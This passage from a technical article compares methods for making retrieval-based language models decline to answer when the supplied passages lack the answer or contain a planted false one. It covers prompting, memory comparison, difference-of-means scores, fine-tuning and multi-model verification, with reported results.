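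Sinha and McDonald tested only one unanswerable example, and another might work better. A builder can most safely assume that adding such an example changes the model's threshold for answering, so the prompt needs retesting on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

### Passages that support a wrong answer

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. In one condition, the models received five retrieved passages on related topics, none containing the answer. In another, a program replaced the right answer in a passage with a false one. For a question about who sang a song, it changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer" and left the rest of the passage unchanged.

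This is the closest parallel to Jia and Liang's distractor sentences. Unlike those sentences, the altered passage does answer the question, though incorrectly, and nothing else in the prompt contradicts it. A reader that is supposed to rely only on the passage is arguably behaving correctly when it repeats the false name.

When the prompt told the models to abstain if the passages weren't sufficient, they answered at most 1% of the questions whose answer was missing. With a misleading passage and the same prompt, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. The table compares five methods, averaged over models and datasets.

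| Method | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Told to abstain if the passages aren't sufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Also told to reason about this first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Compared with the model's answer from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Passages checked against the answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

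The instruction to abstain was at least slightly selective for wrong answers. Of the 378 answers that the models withdrew when given correct passages, 54% had been wrong, compared with about 43% of all the answers they gave without the instruction. Asking for reasoning added little, because the misleading passage contains enough information to answer the question.

The last two methods run the model a second time without any passages to get an answer from memory. The first abstains if the model is confident in this answer and it differs from the one based on the passages. This stops most of the misleading answers, but it also withholds half of the correct answers the model had drawn from correct passages. The second uses a separate model to check whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory. It keeps more good answers but fails when the altered passage contains the same mistake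 as the model's memory. Setiawan presents both for diagnosing the problem, not for deployment. Neither can help much when the model has no relevant information in memory, which will be common with private documents.

### Choosing a method

Prompting is the natural starting point, and often the only option when the model is available solely as a paid service. The prompt should say that the passage may not contain the answer and specify one exact reply for that case. This may be enough for ordinary questions on a single passage. But the builder can't set a numerical threshold this way, and rewording the prompt can change at once how often the model answers unanswerable questions and how often it declines answerable ones.

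If the model's weights are available, the builder can add a difference-of-means score with very little computation. Luo and colleagues computed each direction from 1,200 labelled questions. The score is most likely to help when questions need several pieces of evidence or the documents vary a lot. It doesn't detect wrong answers to answerable questions, so the system also needs a confidence score, either with its own threshold or as part of a learned combination.

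Fine-tuning brings the largest gains when the documents are predictable. In Sekharan and colleagues' tests, it raised the exact-match score of Llama 3 8B on SQuAD 2.0 from 56.9% to 90.9%, above frontier models that had not been fine-tuned. The training data must include unanswerable questions, or the model may stop declining to answer. If the documents later change, a fine-tuned model could judge answerability less accurately than one that was only prompted, as happened with the LoRA adapter.

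An external verifier can check the finished answer from any model, and other language models can serve the same purpose. Sinha and McDonald kept an answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered the question. This reduced false answers by 4 percentage points and increased unnecessary refusals by 1 point, a much better trade-off than adding the extra example to the prompt, but it takes 13 model calls per question. A verifier that compares the answer with the same passage can't detect an error in that passage. If the documents may be wrong, the system has to check the answer against an independent source.
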